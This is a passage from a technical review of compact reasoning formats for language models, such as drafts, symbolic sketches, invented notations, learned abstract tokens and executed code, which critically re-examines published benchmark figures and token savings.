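The shortened traces also gave the models much less text to learn from, which could explain some of the lost points. But Griot and colleagues found that models trained on shortened traces usually did at least as well as models trained on full traces cut off at the same length, so the models learned something from the condensed steps. The smallest models did not lose more points than the larger ones, unlike in Xu and colleagues' tests with prompting.

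Together, the two experiments suggest that unfamiliarity explains only part of the loss. Their results could differ because Griot and colleagues only had their models imitate shortened text, whereas Zhang and colleagues went on to reward correct answers, which lets a model learn which details it needs to keep.

### Drafts for fixing software

In *Chain of Draft for Software Engineering*, Yang (2025) tried the method on a task with long answers, unlike mathematics and trivia questions, whose answers are a few tokens long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to write a code change for each of the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite, which come from bug reports and feature requests on GitHub.

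For a bug in the web framework Django, the plain five-word drafts start with "Find validation method" and "Check list condition logic". Yang also designed four variants that keep the five-word limit but organise the steps:

- The structured variant has fixed slots for the problem, the file, the diagnosis and the planned change.
- The hierarchical variant goes from overall strategy down to individual edits.
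- The iterative variant has the model write a draft, assess it in five words and then refine it.
- The code-specific variant has slots for dependencies, interfaces, implementation and testing.

| Prompt | Average tokens | Share of free-form tokens | Average time | Quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code change only | 277 | 23% | 5.0 s | 6.5 |
| Plain drafts | 658 | 55% | 10.7 s | 8.2 |
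| Code-specific drafts | 724 | 61% | 11.7 s | 8.3 |
| Hierarchical drafts | 768 | 65% | 12.2 s | 8.4 |
| Iterative drafts | 797 | 67% | 12.8 s | 8.6 |
| Structured drafts | 908 | 76% | 13.4 s | 8.5 |
| Free-form reasoning | 1,188 | 100% | 17.6 s | 8.7 |

Plain drafts used 55% of the tokens, a saving of 45%. Yang contrasts this with the 7.6% used in the original paper, which he takes to be a result for mathematics, and argues that software needs more words because its concepts are harder to abbreviate. The fair comparison is with the 21% that drafts used on GSM8K. Much of the remaining difference comes from the code change, which is included in every total and doesn't get shorter when the reasoning does. If we assume that the code change takes about 277 tokens under every prompt, the rest of the response fell from about 911 tokens to 381, which is 42% of its former length. That is still far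 more than a few five-word steps should need, so Claude must have written longer code changes or added text outside the drafts.

The quality scores are weak evidence. A language model graded about 50 of the code changes, with manual checks on some, and Yang lists automated testing as future work, so we don't know how many bugs each prompt fixed. Yang concludes that drafts keep over 90% of the quality of free-form reasoning, but by the same measure, writing no reasoning keeps 75%. Free-form reasoning scored 2.2 points higher than no reasoning, and plain drafts scored 1.7 points higher. The variants' scores are too close to rank them on so few examples.

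Yang also describes individual failures with short drafts. In one task, the language model missed how a login system depended on the database models. In another, which reorganised a Django model, it left out some of the affected code. In a fix for a security hole, it did not work through the possible attacks. All three tasks required keeping track of several connected things at once.

### Chain of Draft on newer models

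Later researchers have mostly used Chain of Draft as a baseline, as Aytes and colleagues did in Sketch-of-Thought. Zhao and colleagues ran it on DeepMath-103K, a large set of difficult mathematics problems, and sorted the problems by how long each model normally reasoned about them. On OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, drafts did worse than the normal prompt on problems that usually took more than 10,000 tokens of reasoning. Zhao and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok-4-Fast and GPT-4o-mini. Drafts saved many tokens, but accuracy often fell sharply as the problems got harder. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o-mini were among the clearest cases.

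Zhao and colleagues' printed prompt for this test contains the instruction and the question but no exemplars, the condition in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so badly. So we can't tell from their results how these models would do with handwritten drafts to imitate. The five-word instruction also wasn't always harmful. Zhao and colleagues' own method gives the model a short hint taken from similar solved problems. When they compared five wordings of the prompt around that hint on GPT-OSS-120B, the one with the five-word instruction was the most accurate.

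Reasoning models may also ignore a length limit that is only stated in the prompt. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that open reasoning models followed instructions about their own reasoning, such as its language, layout or length, less than 25% of the time on the ReasonIF benchmark. Qwen3-32B followed them 13% of the time. Yakovleva and colleagues raised this to 97% by finding the first place where the model broke an instruction, correcting a token or two there, and training only on the corrections. The model's accuracy on the same questions went from 96% to 95%. On types of instruction not seen in training, compliance rose from 2% to 34%, and to 68% with a version of the method that used a fixed set of corrections. They did not test a five-word limit, but these results suggest that many reasoning models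 would ignore one.

Drafts did worst in an agent, a model that works through a task over many rounds and uses tools such as web search. In *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added the Chain of Draft prompt to a Qwen3-VL reasoning model that was answering factual questions about images. Accuracy fell by about 22 points from 66.7%, and token use rose to 6 to 8 times the normal level. They attribute this to the model calling its tools before it had worked out what it needed to know, and then needing many more rounds.

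That may explain part of the loss, but Chen and colleagues report it across the whole range of limits they tried, from 5 words to 5,000 tokens per step, and a limit of 5,000 tokens hardly restricts a step. Something else about the prompt probably disrupted the agent as well, perhaps the instruction to return an answer at the end of the response, which suits a single reply better than a series of tool calls.

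## Symbolic notations matched to the task

A five-word draft is still mostly English, but other notations replace most of the words with symbols. Several use different symbols for different kinds of problem, such as arrows to connect a series of facts, or variables and equations for a calculation.

### Spatial relations as single symbols

Hu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Symbol Prompting for Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested an early version of this idea on a puzzle they call Brick World. Each question describes a stack of bricks one pair at a time. The model has to list the bricks to grab, from the top down, to reach a particular one. Suppose C is on top of B, A is on top of C, and the goal is B. A free-form answer explains each removal in a sentence. With Chain-of-Symbol, the model writes a double slash for "on top of" and joins the pairs into one line:

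```
A//C
C//B
A//C//B
```

It then copies the line from the left until it reaches B, which gives A, C, B.

Symbols suit the spatial relations in the brick puzzle because the puzzle repeats a single relation and only the order of the bricks matters. The symbols leave out the colours mentioned in the question. Once the model joins the pairs of bricks into a line, it can read the answer from that line without going back to the scattered descriptions.

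These are the results for GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, with the average number of tokens in the exemplars' steps in brackets:

| Task | No exemplars | Free-form exemplars | Symbol exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brick World, labels shuffled | 31.8% | 75.1% (407) | 92.6% (139) |
| Brick World, labels and sentences shuffled | 28.2% | 43.0% (407) | 69.7% (139) |
| The same, with bricks also in front of each other | 9.8% | 14.9% (546) | 28.9% (341) |
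| Finding the nearest landmark | 52.8% | 53.6% (390) | 74.9% (239) |
| Moving objects between boxes | 18.6% | 64.1% (653) | 68.4% (534) |

The headline result, a rise in accuracy from 31.8% to 92.6%, compares using no exemplars with using five symbolic ones. Five free-form exemplars raised accuracy to 75.1%, so the symbols account for about 17.5 of the 61 points.

Some of those 17 points may come from flaws in the free-form exemplars. In one of the five that Hu and colleagues print, the target brick is already on top, but the solution removes two others first. Another lists the stack in the wrong order before reaching the right answer. Accuracy with free-form exemplars also had a standard deviation of 10 points across three exemplar sets, compared with 2 for symbols. The symbol exemplars are inconsistent too, as four write the stack from the top down and one from the bottom up.

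The choice of symbol hardly mattered, though a comma did slightly better than the others, but leaving out the symbol lowered accuracy sharply. Model size mattered more than the choice of symbol, as the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 often did no better with symbols than with sentences, while the 70-billion version clearly did. The benefit was also smaller on SPARTUN, an existing set of questions with many more types of spatial relation, where GPT-4's accuracy rose from 69.8% to 72.6% and the exemplars' steps shrank only from 198 tokens to 167.

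### Sketch-of-Thought

Aytes and colleagues extended the approach to general questions. Their method, Sketch-of-Thought, has three notations:

| Notation | Intended for | Question | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Chaining | Linked facts | Which vitamin is essential for blood clotting? | #blood_clotting → #vitamin_K |
| Chunked Symbolism | Calculations | What current flows at 12 volts through 4 ohms? | V = 12V, R = 4Ω, I = 12 / 4 = 3A |
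| Expert Lexicons | Technical fields | Is MONA, a heart-attack treatment, risky for someone allergic to aspirin? | MONA → Morphine, O2, Nitrates, Aspirin, so Aspirin ∈ MONA |

Each notation has its own prompt, with about a page of instructions and three exemplars. The Chunked Symbolism prompt instructs the model to define its variables first and do one calculation per line. This avoids a weakness of the equation-only exemplars given to LaMDA and PaLM, which put a whole problem into a single expression. On the tank problem, a model following these rules would write lines such as "drained = 15*6 = 90 L", so its output would include the intermediate results.

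A classifier picks the notation. Aytes and colleagues built it by training DistilBERT, a small language model, on 14,200 questions that GPT-4o had sorted into the three groups. It reads only the question, with a placeholder for any long passage or image, and it agreed with GPT-4o on 96.4% of the test questions. In practice, it mostly assigned one notation to each dataset, choosing the same one for at least 148 of the 150 questions in 12 of the 15 datasets. The main exception was DROP, a set of numerical questions about passages of text, which it split almost evenly between equations and arrows.

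Aytes and colleagues did not report what happens when a question gets the wrong notation. Their results therefore show how well the whole system works, but not how much of that comes from matching the notation to the task.

### Results by task and model

The main test covered seven models, with three runs on each question. Averaged over all of them, sketches scored 77.99% with 60 output tokens, compared with 79.06% and 228 tokens for full sentences. The table breaks this down by task and includes their retest of Chain of Draft:

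| Task | Full sentences | Sketches | Drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 80.0% (219) | 78.0% (78) | 69.2% (66) |
| Common sense | 88.5% (193) | 87.6% (39) | 86.2% (45) |
| Logic | 64.7% (291) | 62.8% (75) | 63.8% (58) |
| Multi-hop | 77.9% (171) | 80.5% (46) | 78.3% (49) |
| Science | 89.8% (227) | 87.8% (38) | 87.0% (48) |
| Medicine | 67.7% (294) | 66.4% (77) | 61.1% (60) |

Sketches beat full sentences on average only on multi-hop questions, which require combining facts from several passages. All seven models improved on these questions overall, but while sketches raised accuracy by an average of 5.7 points on MuSiQue, they lowered it by about half a point on HotpotQA. Drafts also raised accuracy by 2 points on MuSiQue, so part of the sketches' benefit there may come from brevity rather than the arrows.

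Aytes and colleagues' results in mathematics are less favourable than their claim that sketches match or exceed free-form reasoning for nearly all models. With sketches, Qwen2.5-32B gained almost 3 points and GPT-4o gained less than 1, while the two smaller Qwen models lost less than half a point. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 3 points, and the two Llama models lost 6 and 8. On GSM8K, Claude fell from 98.0% with free-form reasoning to 90.2% with sketches, about the same as its 89.1% with drafts.

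The Llama models also lost the most across all 15 datasets:

| Model | Full sentences | Sketches | Drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.2% (222) | 82.3% (57) | 77.3% (45) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.5% (187) | 80.3% (56) | 75.6% (50) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.0% (193) | 74.6% (58) | 72.6% (46) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6% (247) | 70.2% (57) | 66.6% (56) |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 72.4% (251) | 69.4% (55) | 66.7% (52) |
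| GPT-4o | 84.6% (240) | 84.6% (57) | 78.4% (60) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.0% (258) | 84.5% (80) | 83.5% (77) |

With 150 questions per dataset, each question is worth two-thirds of a percentage point, so small differences for one model on one dataset mean little. The averages are more reliable, and they suggest that sketches barely lower accuracy for the larger models and lower it by 1 to 3 points for the smaller ones.

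Aytes and colleagues also tried sketches with self-consistency, which samples several answers to a question and takes a majority vote. Accuracy stayed at about 82% while tokens fell from 680 to 176. But on GQA, a set of questions about images, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 72.7% with sketches. The lack of images in the exemplars may have contributed.

### Was the comparison with drafts fair?

Drafts and sketches were almost equally short, at 55 and 60 tokens, but compared with full sentences, drafts lowered accuracy by 4.7 points and sketches by only 1.1. Drafts lost the most accuracy in mathematics. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-32B scored 94.9% with full sentences, 95.8% with sketches and 67.8% with drafts. GPT-4o fell from 94.7% to 89.8% with drafts, close to the 4-point drop that Xu and colleagues found.

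GPT-4o averaged 46.33% on medical questions with drafts, against 75.22% with full sentences and 72.44% with sketches, mostly because of a very low score on one of the two datasets. On MedQA, which uses medical exam questions, it scored 80.67% with drafts, about 5 points below full sentences. On PubMedQA, where the options are yes, no and maybe, it scored 12.00%, while random guessing would get about a third right. The PubMedQA score suggests that GPT-4o either kept choosing an option that was rarely correct, such as "maybe", or answered in a form that the marking program rejected, so it is probably a poor measure of GPT-4o's medical reasoning. Without PubMedQA, GPT-4o's overall average loss from drafts shrinks from 6.2 points to 2.9.

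The exemplars also favoured sketches. Each sketch notation got three exemplars suited to its kind of question, while the other methods got three in total, one each for common sense, mathematics and specialised subjects. A model answering a mathematics question therefore saw three mathematical sketches but only one mathematical draft. For every method, Qwen2.5-32B wrote candidate exemplars, and Aytes and colleagues picked the ones that best showed the intended style.

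This matters because Xu and colleagues found, in tests without exemplars, that drafts depend on exemplars far more than full sentences do. Some of the advantage of sketches over drafts could come from more relevant exemplars, but we can't tell how much. Full sentences also had less relevant exemplars than sketches, so the 1-point gap between those two could be an underestimate.

### Notations that models invent

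People designed all the notations above, but in *When LLMs Develop Languages*, Pei, Huang and Wang (2026) had models design their own. Their method, Communicative Language Symbolism Routing, appeared at ICML 2026. The conference's plain-language summary of the paper describes the goal as notations that the models can read, whether or not people can.

The model writes each notation on a card, a text of 500 to 2,000 tokens that lists the symbols, their meanings and the rules for combining them. Pei and colleagues develop the cards by a form of selection:

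1. The model reads a few dozen solved questions and invents a notation that should solve similar ones in as few tokens as possible. Repeating this with different questions produces about 100 cards.
2. The model uses each card to answer a new batch of questions.
3. Pei and colleagues keep the shortest correct answers and show them to the model along with the cards behind them. The model then refines or combines those cards.
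4. The best cards pass to the next generation unchanged, and the cycle repeats. The main tests use the fifth generation.

The prompt asks for a symbol table, a grammar and an answer format, but nobody edits the cards by hand. The resulting notations are fairly familiar. One uses short labels for steps such as "assume", "define" and "reason", and another abbreviates mathematical terms, such as "Me" for mean. Pei and colleagues attribute this familiarity to the models' training on human language and mathematics.

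To answer a new question, the same model first acts as a router. It names one or two subject categories, reads a one-line summary of each card in them, and writes a short plan. The plan can use one card, take a vote among answers from several cards, or pass the output of one card to the next. In one example from Pei and colleagues, a force of 10 newtons pulls a 2-kilogram mass. A physics card produces a = F/m, and an algebra card fills in the numbers.

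These are the results for Qwen3-8B, including Pei and colleagues' own tests of drafts and sketches:

| Benchmark | Full sentences | Drafts | Sketches | Invented notations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 60.2% (276) | 55.6% (125) | 58.5% (118) | 60.4% (96) |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 49.1% (1,085) | 42.7% (282) | 45.2% (228) | 47.7% (228) |
| GSM8K | 90.9% (243) | 85.4% (100) | 90.3% (107) | 91.2% (89) |
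| MATH-500 | 87.2% (878) | 74.5% (389) | 81.3% (294) | 86.8% (257) |
| AIME 2021–24 | 46.1% (4,234) | 30.2% (2,610) | 38.0% (2,637) | 43.7% (2,361) |
| ScienceQA | 77.8% (75) | 76.2% (46) | 79.3% (45) | 77.8% (35) |
| HotpotQA | 66.4% (134) | 63.2% (58) | 65.8% (63) | 66.4% (48) |

On GSM8K, sketches were nearly as accurate as full sentences, as they had been for the Qwen models in Aytes and colleagues' tests. Sketches reduced accuracy more on harder mathematics, by 6 points on MATH-500 and 8 on AIME. The invented notations reduced it by 0.4 and 2.4 points, respectively. With a DeepSeek-R1 reasoning model, the invented notations caused larger drops, from 91.2% to 88.1% on MATH-500 and from 86.2% to 82.5% on AIME.

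Pei and colleagues summarise the saving as three to six times fewer generated tokens. Across the 28 combinations of model and benchmark in their main results, the saving ranges from 1.6 to 5 times and is at least three times in only 12.

The token counts are also questionable. They are supposed to include everything the model generates, including the router's output, but not the input tokens for reading the cards. Pei and colleagues say a routing plan takes up to a few tens of tokens, yet Llama 3 8B averages only 14 tokens per question on HotpotQA. That seems too few for a plan, two routing steps and an answer.

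More rounds of reasoning gave higher accuracy. When Qwen3-8B always used three rounds in a separate comparison, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 86.8% to 89.7%, and its token use rose from 257 to 417. Pei and colleagues write that letting the router choose the number of rounds gives the best accuracy, but three fixed rounds scored higher on all five benchmarks in that comparison. Qwen3-8B reasoning in full sentences scored 43.8% on GPQA in the same comparison and 49.1% in the main results, so differences of a few points on GPQA deserve caution.

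Notations didn't always transfer well between models. When Qwen3-8B used cards that the smaller Qwen3-4B had written, it lost 5 points on MATH-500 and almost 6 on GPQA. Qwen3-4B lost less than 2 points on either benchmark when it used cards from Qwen3-8B. But Qwen3-32B matched its full-sentence accuracy with cards from Qwen3-8B, so cards from a weaker model don't always reduce accuracy.

Two of the printed examples show how much these notations can omit. In one, the model has to find the mean of all three-digit palindromes. It notes that there are 90, writes their sum as 49,500 without showing any working, and divides to get the correct answer, 550. In the other, it has to count the ways to seat eight people around a table so that no two of three particular people sit next to each other. The model writes a product of three factors, (n − 1)!, (n − k − 1)! and n − k, with n = 8 and k = 3. This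 product equals 604,800, but the model gives the correct answer, 1,440. It therefore can't have found the answer by the steps it wrote, and Pei and colleagues warn that such traces are not guaranteed to be faithful.

### Dense steps and a readable answer

A compact notation can be hard for users to follow. *Dual-Density Inference for Efficient Language Model Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by separating the reasoning from the explanation. Its system, Denser, classifies each question as mathematics, logic, code or general knowledge. The model reasons in a suitable dense notation, such as equations, propositional logic or pseudocode, then rewrites the result as a normal explanation.

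With Qwen3-14B, Denser used 58.7% fewer tokens than reasoning in full sentences and was 4 to 7 points more accurate on all eight datasets. Accuracy rose from 83.6% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 41.2% to 47.9% on MATH. The time per problem on GSM8K fell by only 27.8%, from 58.3 seconds to 42.1.

Denser improves accuracy more consistently than any other prompted notation here, perhaps partly because its full-sentence baseline was weak. In Pei and colleagues' tests, the smaller Qwen3-8B scored 90.9% on GSM8K and 87.2% on the MATH-500 sample with full sentences. The larger model from the same family used to test Denser should have scored higher than 83.6% and 41.2%. Different settings or answer marking may explain the gap, but Denser's gains could partly come from fixing whatever held back the full-sentence version.

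Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested the value of matching notation to task, which Aytes and colleagues did not. Average accuracy fell by 1.9 points when they removed the adaptation to each subject, and by 2.4 points when they used the same level of density for every question. These results give modest support for matching. However, the full system's average in this experiment, 78.2%, is inconsistent with the 74.4% average of the eight main scores.

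Gains were generally largest where people already have an efficient notation. Accuracy rose by 11 points on geometric reasoning and by more than 9 on algebra and propositional logic, but by about 4 on questions about causes and comparisons. Arithmetic gained only 5 points, and Zhao, Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because models already write arithmetic in standard symbols in free-form reasoning, which leaves less to improve.

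In their worked example, the model evaluates an integral by adding five fractions. In its dense steps, it converts these to 120ths, rounds one to 68.57, and arrives at 0.43/120, which it turns into 1/280. The readable explanation instead uses a common denominator of 280 and gets exactly 1/280. This explanation is correct and easier to follow, but it describes a calculation the model did not do in its dense steps.

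### Symbols that a model learns in training

Abstract Chain-of-Thought, from IBM Research, removes readable content from the reasoning altogether. It is a training method, so a prompt cannot reproduce it. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) added 64 new tokens to a model's vocabulary. The tokens have names like A, F and BB but no meaning at first. The trained model writes up to 128 of them before it answers in normal text.

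In the first stage of training, the model receives a question, a full written solution, a string of the new tokens and the answer, but it can use only the question and the new tokens to predict the answer. Anything useful from the written solution therefore has to pass through those tokens. The model then learns to generate the tokens from the question alone, and the two steps alternate for three rounds. Reinforcement learning follows, with another model scoring the answers.

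Ramji and colleagues compared the result with the same models trained on ordinary written reasoning. These are the scores for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, with average tokens for the reasoning and the answer together:

| Version of the model | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, full sentences | 82.4% | 1,205 |
| Trained with identical pause tokens | 78.6% | 142 |
| Trained to drop its written steps gradually | 88.6% | 169 |
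| Abstract tokens, without reinforcement learning | 88.0% | 173 |
| Abstract tokens, full training | 90.8% | 144 |
| Full sentences, full training | 92.6% | 1,671 |

The abstract tokens came within 2 points of trained free-form reasoning while using less than a tenth as many tokens. They did far better than the pause tokens, which resemble the rows of dots in earlier experiments. But a model trained to answer without written steps scored 88.6%, slightly more than the model with abstract tokens scored before reinforcement learning. Much of the gain over the original model may come from training, and the symbols themselves may add little.

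The order of the symbols matters somewhat. Shuffling them lowered accuracy from 90.6% to 82.8%, and keeping only the first 32 lowered it to 84.6%. A model that used them only as extra computing time would probably have been less sensitive to their order.

Results were also close on harder questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a difficult subset of GPQA, the model scored 50.5% with 174 tokens, while the model trained to reason in full sentences scored 51.5% with 1,382. On the 2025 AIME, the scores were 24.4% and 25.6%, a gap equal to one answer in 90. But the first model used an average of 3,438 tokens per AIME problem. At most 128 of those could be abstract, and nearly all the rest were ordinary text in the answer.

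## Code and formal languages as the written steps

The Python version of the tank problem contains no results, so its usefulness depends on what runs it. Without an interpreter, the model has to work out the answer itself, either immediately or by tracing the program in text, which takes more tokens. Similarly, a program called a solver can derive what follows from logical formulas, or the model can try to do that itself.

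An interpreter or solver that runs a model's written steps computes the answer from them, whereas a model that writes both the steps and the answer could have reached the answer some other way. However, part of any gain from running the steps comes from the tool, so the gain doesn't show that code is a better notation for a model to reason in.

### Program-aided prompting

Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, wrote exemplars whose steps were Python statements, such as `money_left = money_initial - money_spent`. They left out the answers, so the model learned to write a program and stop, and an interpreter then ran it. They tested this with Codex, an OpenAI model for code, on GSM8K and on GSM-Hard, a version in which they replaced one number in each question with a random one of up to seven digits:

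| Method | GSM8K | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 19.7% | 5.0% |
| Free-form reasoning | 65.6% | 23.1% |
| Program, run by an interpreter | 72.0% | 61.2% |

Most of the difference on GSM-Hard probably comes from arithmetic. In 16 of 25 cases that Gao and colleagues checked, Codex's free-form reasoning was almost the same with large numbers as with small ones.

When Codex wrote the program but had to work out the result itself, without an interpreter, its accuracy on GSM8K fell to 23.2%, barely above answering immediately and far below free-form reasoning. Code was a poor notation for Codex without an interpreter, probably because the programs contained no intermediate results.

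The descriptive variable names also mattered, even though they don't affect the program's output. When Gao and colleagues removed the comments and replaced the names with random characters, accuracy on questions about dates and coloured objects fell below that of free-form reasoning. Shortening `money_spent` to `d` saves tokens but removes a reminder of what the number stands for.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) independently developed the same idea in *Program of Thoughts Prompting* and reported an average gain of about 12% over free-form reasoning on eight sets of mathematical and financial questions. In 2023, Lyu and colleagues extended it beyond arithmetic with Faithful Chain-of-Thought. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) explains that the model translates a question into symbolic steps, and a tool suited to the problem, such as a Python interpreter or a planning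 program, then derives the answer.

The name refers to the link between steps and answer. *Logic-LM* (2023), a similar method for logic puzzles, guarantees faithful reasoning only if the translation is correct. If the translation is wrong, the answer still follows from it but solves a different problem.

### The same program with and without an interpreter

Comparing prose with executed code changes both the notation and who does the calculation. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, separated the two by adding a condition in which the model writes a program, traces it in text and gives the result. They then ran the same program in Python. The main test covered six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 1,113 problems such as long arithmetic, shortest paths and scheduling. They tested two stronger models on a smaller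 set:

| Models | Prose | Program, traced by the model | Program, run in Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six main models | 17.2% | 17.4% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6% | 41.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.7% | 73.4% | 77.5% |

When the six main models worked out a program's result themselves, they did about as well as with prose, unlike Codex. This is probably because the prompt asked them to reason through the program before answering, which gave them room to write intermediate values. That reasoning also means this condition was not compact. Running the code in Python added 31 points. The executed answer was right and the model's own answer wrong in 33% of cases, while the reverse happened in under 2%.

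The result for Claude Opus 4.6 is unreliable because Tong and colleagues calculated each score from only the responses they could parse, which for the traced programs was 158 of 350. If we count the rest as wrong, Opus scores about 50% with prose, 33% when tracing and 31% with Python, which reverses the order. With the same correction, GPT-5.4 still scores higher when the code is run, at 50% against 43% for prose.

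The main averages may also be too low, because every condition scored zero on 106 problems, including some on sorting and scheduling. Python can sort a list in one line, so a mismatch in the expected answer format seems more likely than 106 genuine failures.

Tong and colleagues tested whether programs lose information that prose keeps by having models translate their programs back into prose and giving them the translations as hints. Across three models, the translations helped about as much as the original prose reasoning. But in a closer look at Claude Haiku 4.5, accuracy was 32.7% with no hint, 55.7% with the original prose and at most 50.0% with a translation, so either the programs or the translations left something out.

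### Algebra by computer

In *SymCode*, Bagheri Nezhad, Li and Agrawal (2025) had models solve competition problems by writing a Python script that uses SymPy, a library for exact algebra. They prompted the models to comment on each step and to include checks that stop the script if a solution breaks the problem's conditions. A second version returns any error message to the model, which can correct the script and try again.

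| Model | Benchmark | Free-form | SymCode | SymCode with retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B | MATH-500 | 61.2% | 64.4% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | OlympiadBench | 34.4% | 31.2% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | AIME 2024–25 | 20.0% | 25.0% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | MATH-500 | 93.4% | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | OlympiadBench | 63.2% | 76.8% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | AIME 2024–25 | 51.6% | 61.7% | 65.0% |
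| GPT-OSS-20B | MATH-500 | 88.4% | 90.4% | 93.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | OlympiadBench | 22.4% | 35.2% | 38.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | AIME 2024–25 | 11.6% | 18.3% | 21.6% |

The gains were largest on the harder benchmarks, OlympiadBench and AIME, but GPT-OSS's free-form scores there look too low. GPT-OSS is a reasoning model that solved 88% of MATH-500, yet it did worse on AIME than Llama, which solved 61% of MATH-500. A limit on response length, or some other factor unrelated to ability, may have lowered its scores.

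SymCode averaged 699 output tokens, compared with 2,991 for free-form reasoning, and retries raised its average to 890. These averages include GPT-OSS's reasoning trace but not the hidden reasoning that GPT-5-nano does before writing its output. For GPT-5-nano, they therefore compare only the length of a script with the length of a visible explanation.

Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues also removed parts of the method one after another and tested GPT-5-nano on AIME. Accuracy fell from 65.0% to 61.7% without retries, then to 58.5% without the checks, and to 48.3% when ordinary numerical Python replaced the algebra library SymPy. The last figure is slightly below free-form reasoning, so on these problems the gain came more from SymPy and the checks than from writing code.

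SymCode also changed the kinds of mistakes GPT-5-nano made on AIME. With Tree of Thoughts, a prose method that explores several lines of reasoning, 41% of its errors were arithmetic and 34% were logical. With SymCode, 56% came from misreading the problem and 31% from misusing the library, although these shares seem to come from only 16 errors. Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues say the method struggles with geometric proofs, proofs by induction and counting arguments that are hard to express in SymPy.

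### One logic problem in four languages

Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025), in *Intermediate Languages Matter*, tested whether the choice of formal language affects accuracy. Seven models translated logic puzzles, such as "Each cat is a carnivore. Fae is a cat", and a solver decided whether the conclusion followed. The languages were:

- first-order logic in its usual notation
- first-order logic in the syntax of NLTK, a Python library
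- Answer Set Programming (ASP), which describes a problem as a set of rules
- Pyke, which uses if-then rules

These are the average scores on two sets of puzzles, with three of the models shown separately:

| Language | All seven models | Llama 8B | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | 65.3% | 52.0% | 72.9% | 85.5% |
| NLTK | 60.4% | 54.9% | 72.7% | 80.3% |
| ASP | 53.9% | 6.8% | 61.0% | 88.8% |
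| Pyke | 45.8% | 20.8% | 59.8% | 77.3% |

The first two rows come closest to testing notation alone. Both notations express the same logic, and Beiser and colleagues converted the usual one to NLTK's before passing it to the same solver. The 5-point difference could be due to chance, since each average has a standard error of almost 3 points. The 20-point difference between first-order logic and Pyke is much less likely to be due to chance.

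Some errors were specific to one language. In Pyke, models left out line breaks. ASP has two kinds of negation, and models combined them in ways its grammar doesn't allow. Beiser and colleagues suspect that models do better in languages that are common in their training data. Xu and colleagues explain poor drafts the same way. This would account for Llama 8B's 6.8% in ASP, a language in which the much larger DeepSeek-R1 did best.

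Formal languages helped small models most. GPT-4o-mini's best score rose from 84% with free-form reasoning to 100% with first-order logic. DeepSeek-32B reached 98.8% with free-form reasoning and no more than 96% in any formal language. The comparison is biased towards the formal languages, because each was tried with eight prompt styles and free-form reasoning with only one.

### Problems that don't fit the notation

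An executable notation can express only what its interpreter supports. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters to write their steps as a graph in which each node is a number or an operation on earlier nodes. A program then computes the last node. The output was up to 6.1 times shorter than that of models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

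On a modified GSM8K, the graph models averaged 35%, against 24% for models trained on prose solutions. Senatorov and colleagues had redefined addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to prevent models from using memorised answers. This favoured the graph models, because the program did the unfamiliar arithmetic for them. On MATH, the graph models averaged 19%, compared with 61% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Senatorov and colleagues point out that the models had probably seen many MATH problems before, which would help them answer from memory. Competition algebra and geometry may also be hard to write as a chain of operations on numbers.

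An alternative is to let the model decide when to write code. Zhang, Colas and colleagues (2025), in *Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks*, had models alternate between prose and short programs for up to ten turns, and returned each program's output to the model. Each model solved five practice problems per task, and the two most useful solutions became its exemplars.

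Across eight tasks, from fixing typos to logic puzzles, four ordinary models averaged 66.5% with this method, while reasoning models from the same developers averaged 61.9%. The method used 10% to 81% fewer tokens, depending on the model. However, the reasoning models did better on AIME, scoring 71.8% against 48.8%.

The code helped, since DeepSeek V3 averaged 70.1% with exemplars that contained it and 50.1% with prose-only exemplars chosen in the same way. The exemplars also mattered. In a puzzle about combining ten numbers to reach a target, the four models averaged 39.7% with prose, 31.3% with code but no exemplars, and 89.5% with both.

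### Valid programs for the wrong problem

An interpreter can't tell whether a program represents the question correctly. In the tank problem, a model might misread "until it is three-quarters full" as "by three-quarters of a tank" and write:

```
added = 0.75*240
print(added / 10)
```

This runs without errors and prints 18 instead of 3. A check that the answer is positive would pass, and retries wouldn't help because there is no error message to respond to.

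Such failures appear to be common. In Tong and colleagues' main test, 70% of the failures were programs that ran normally but gave wrong answers. Only 9% were syntax errors, and the rest were crashes or timeouts. Some of the wrong answers may come from a bad algorithm rather than a misreading, but the interpreter can't detect either.

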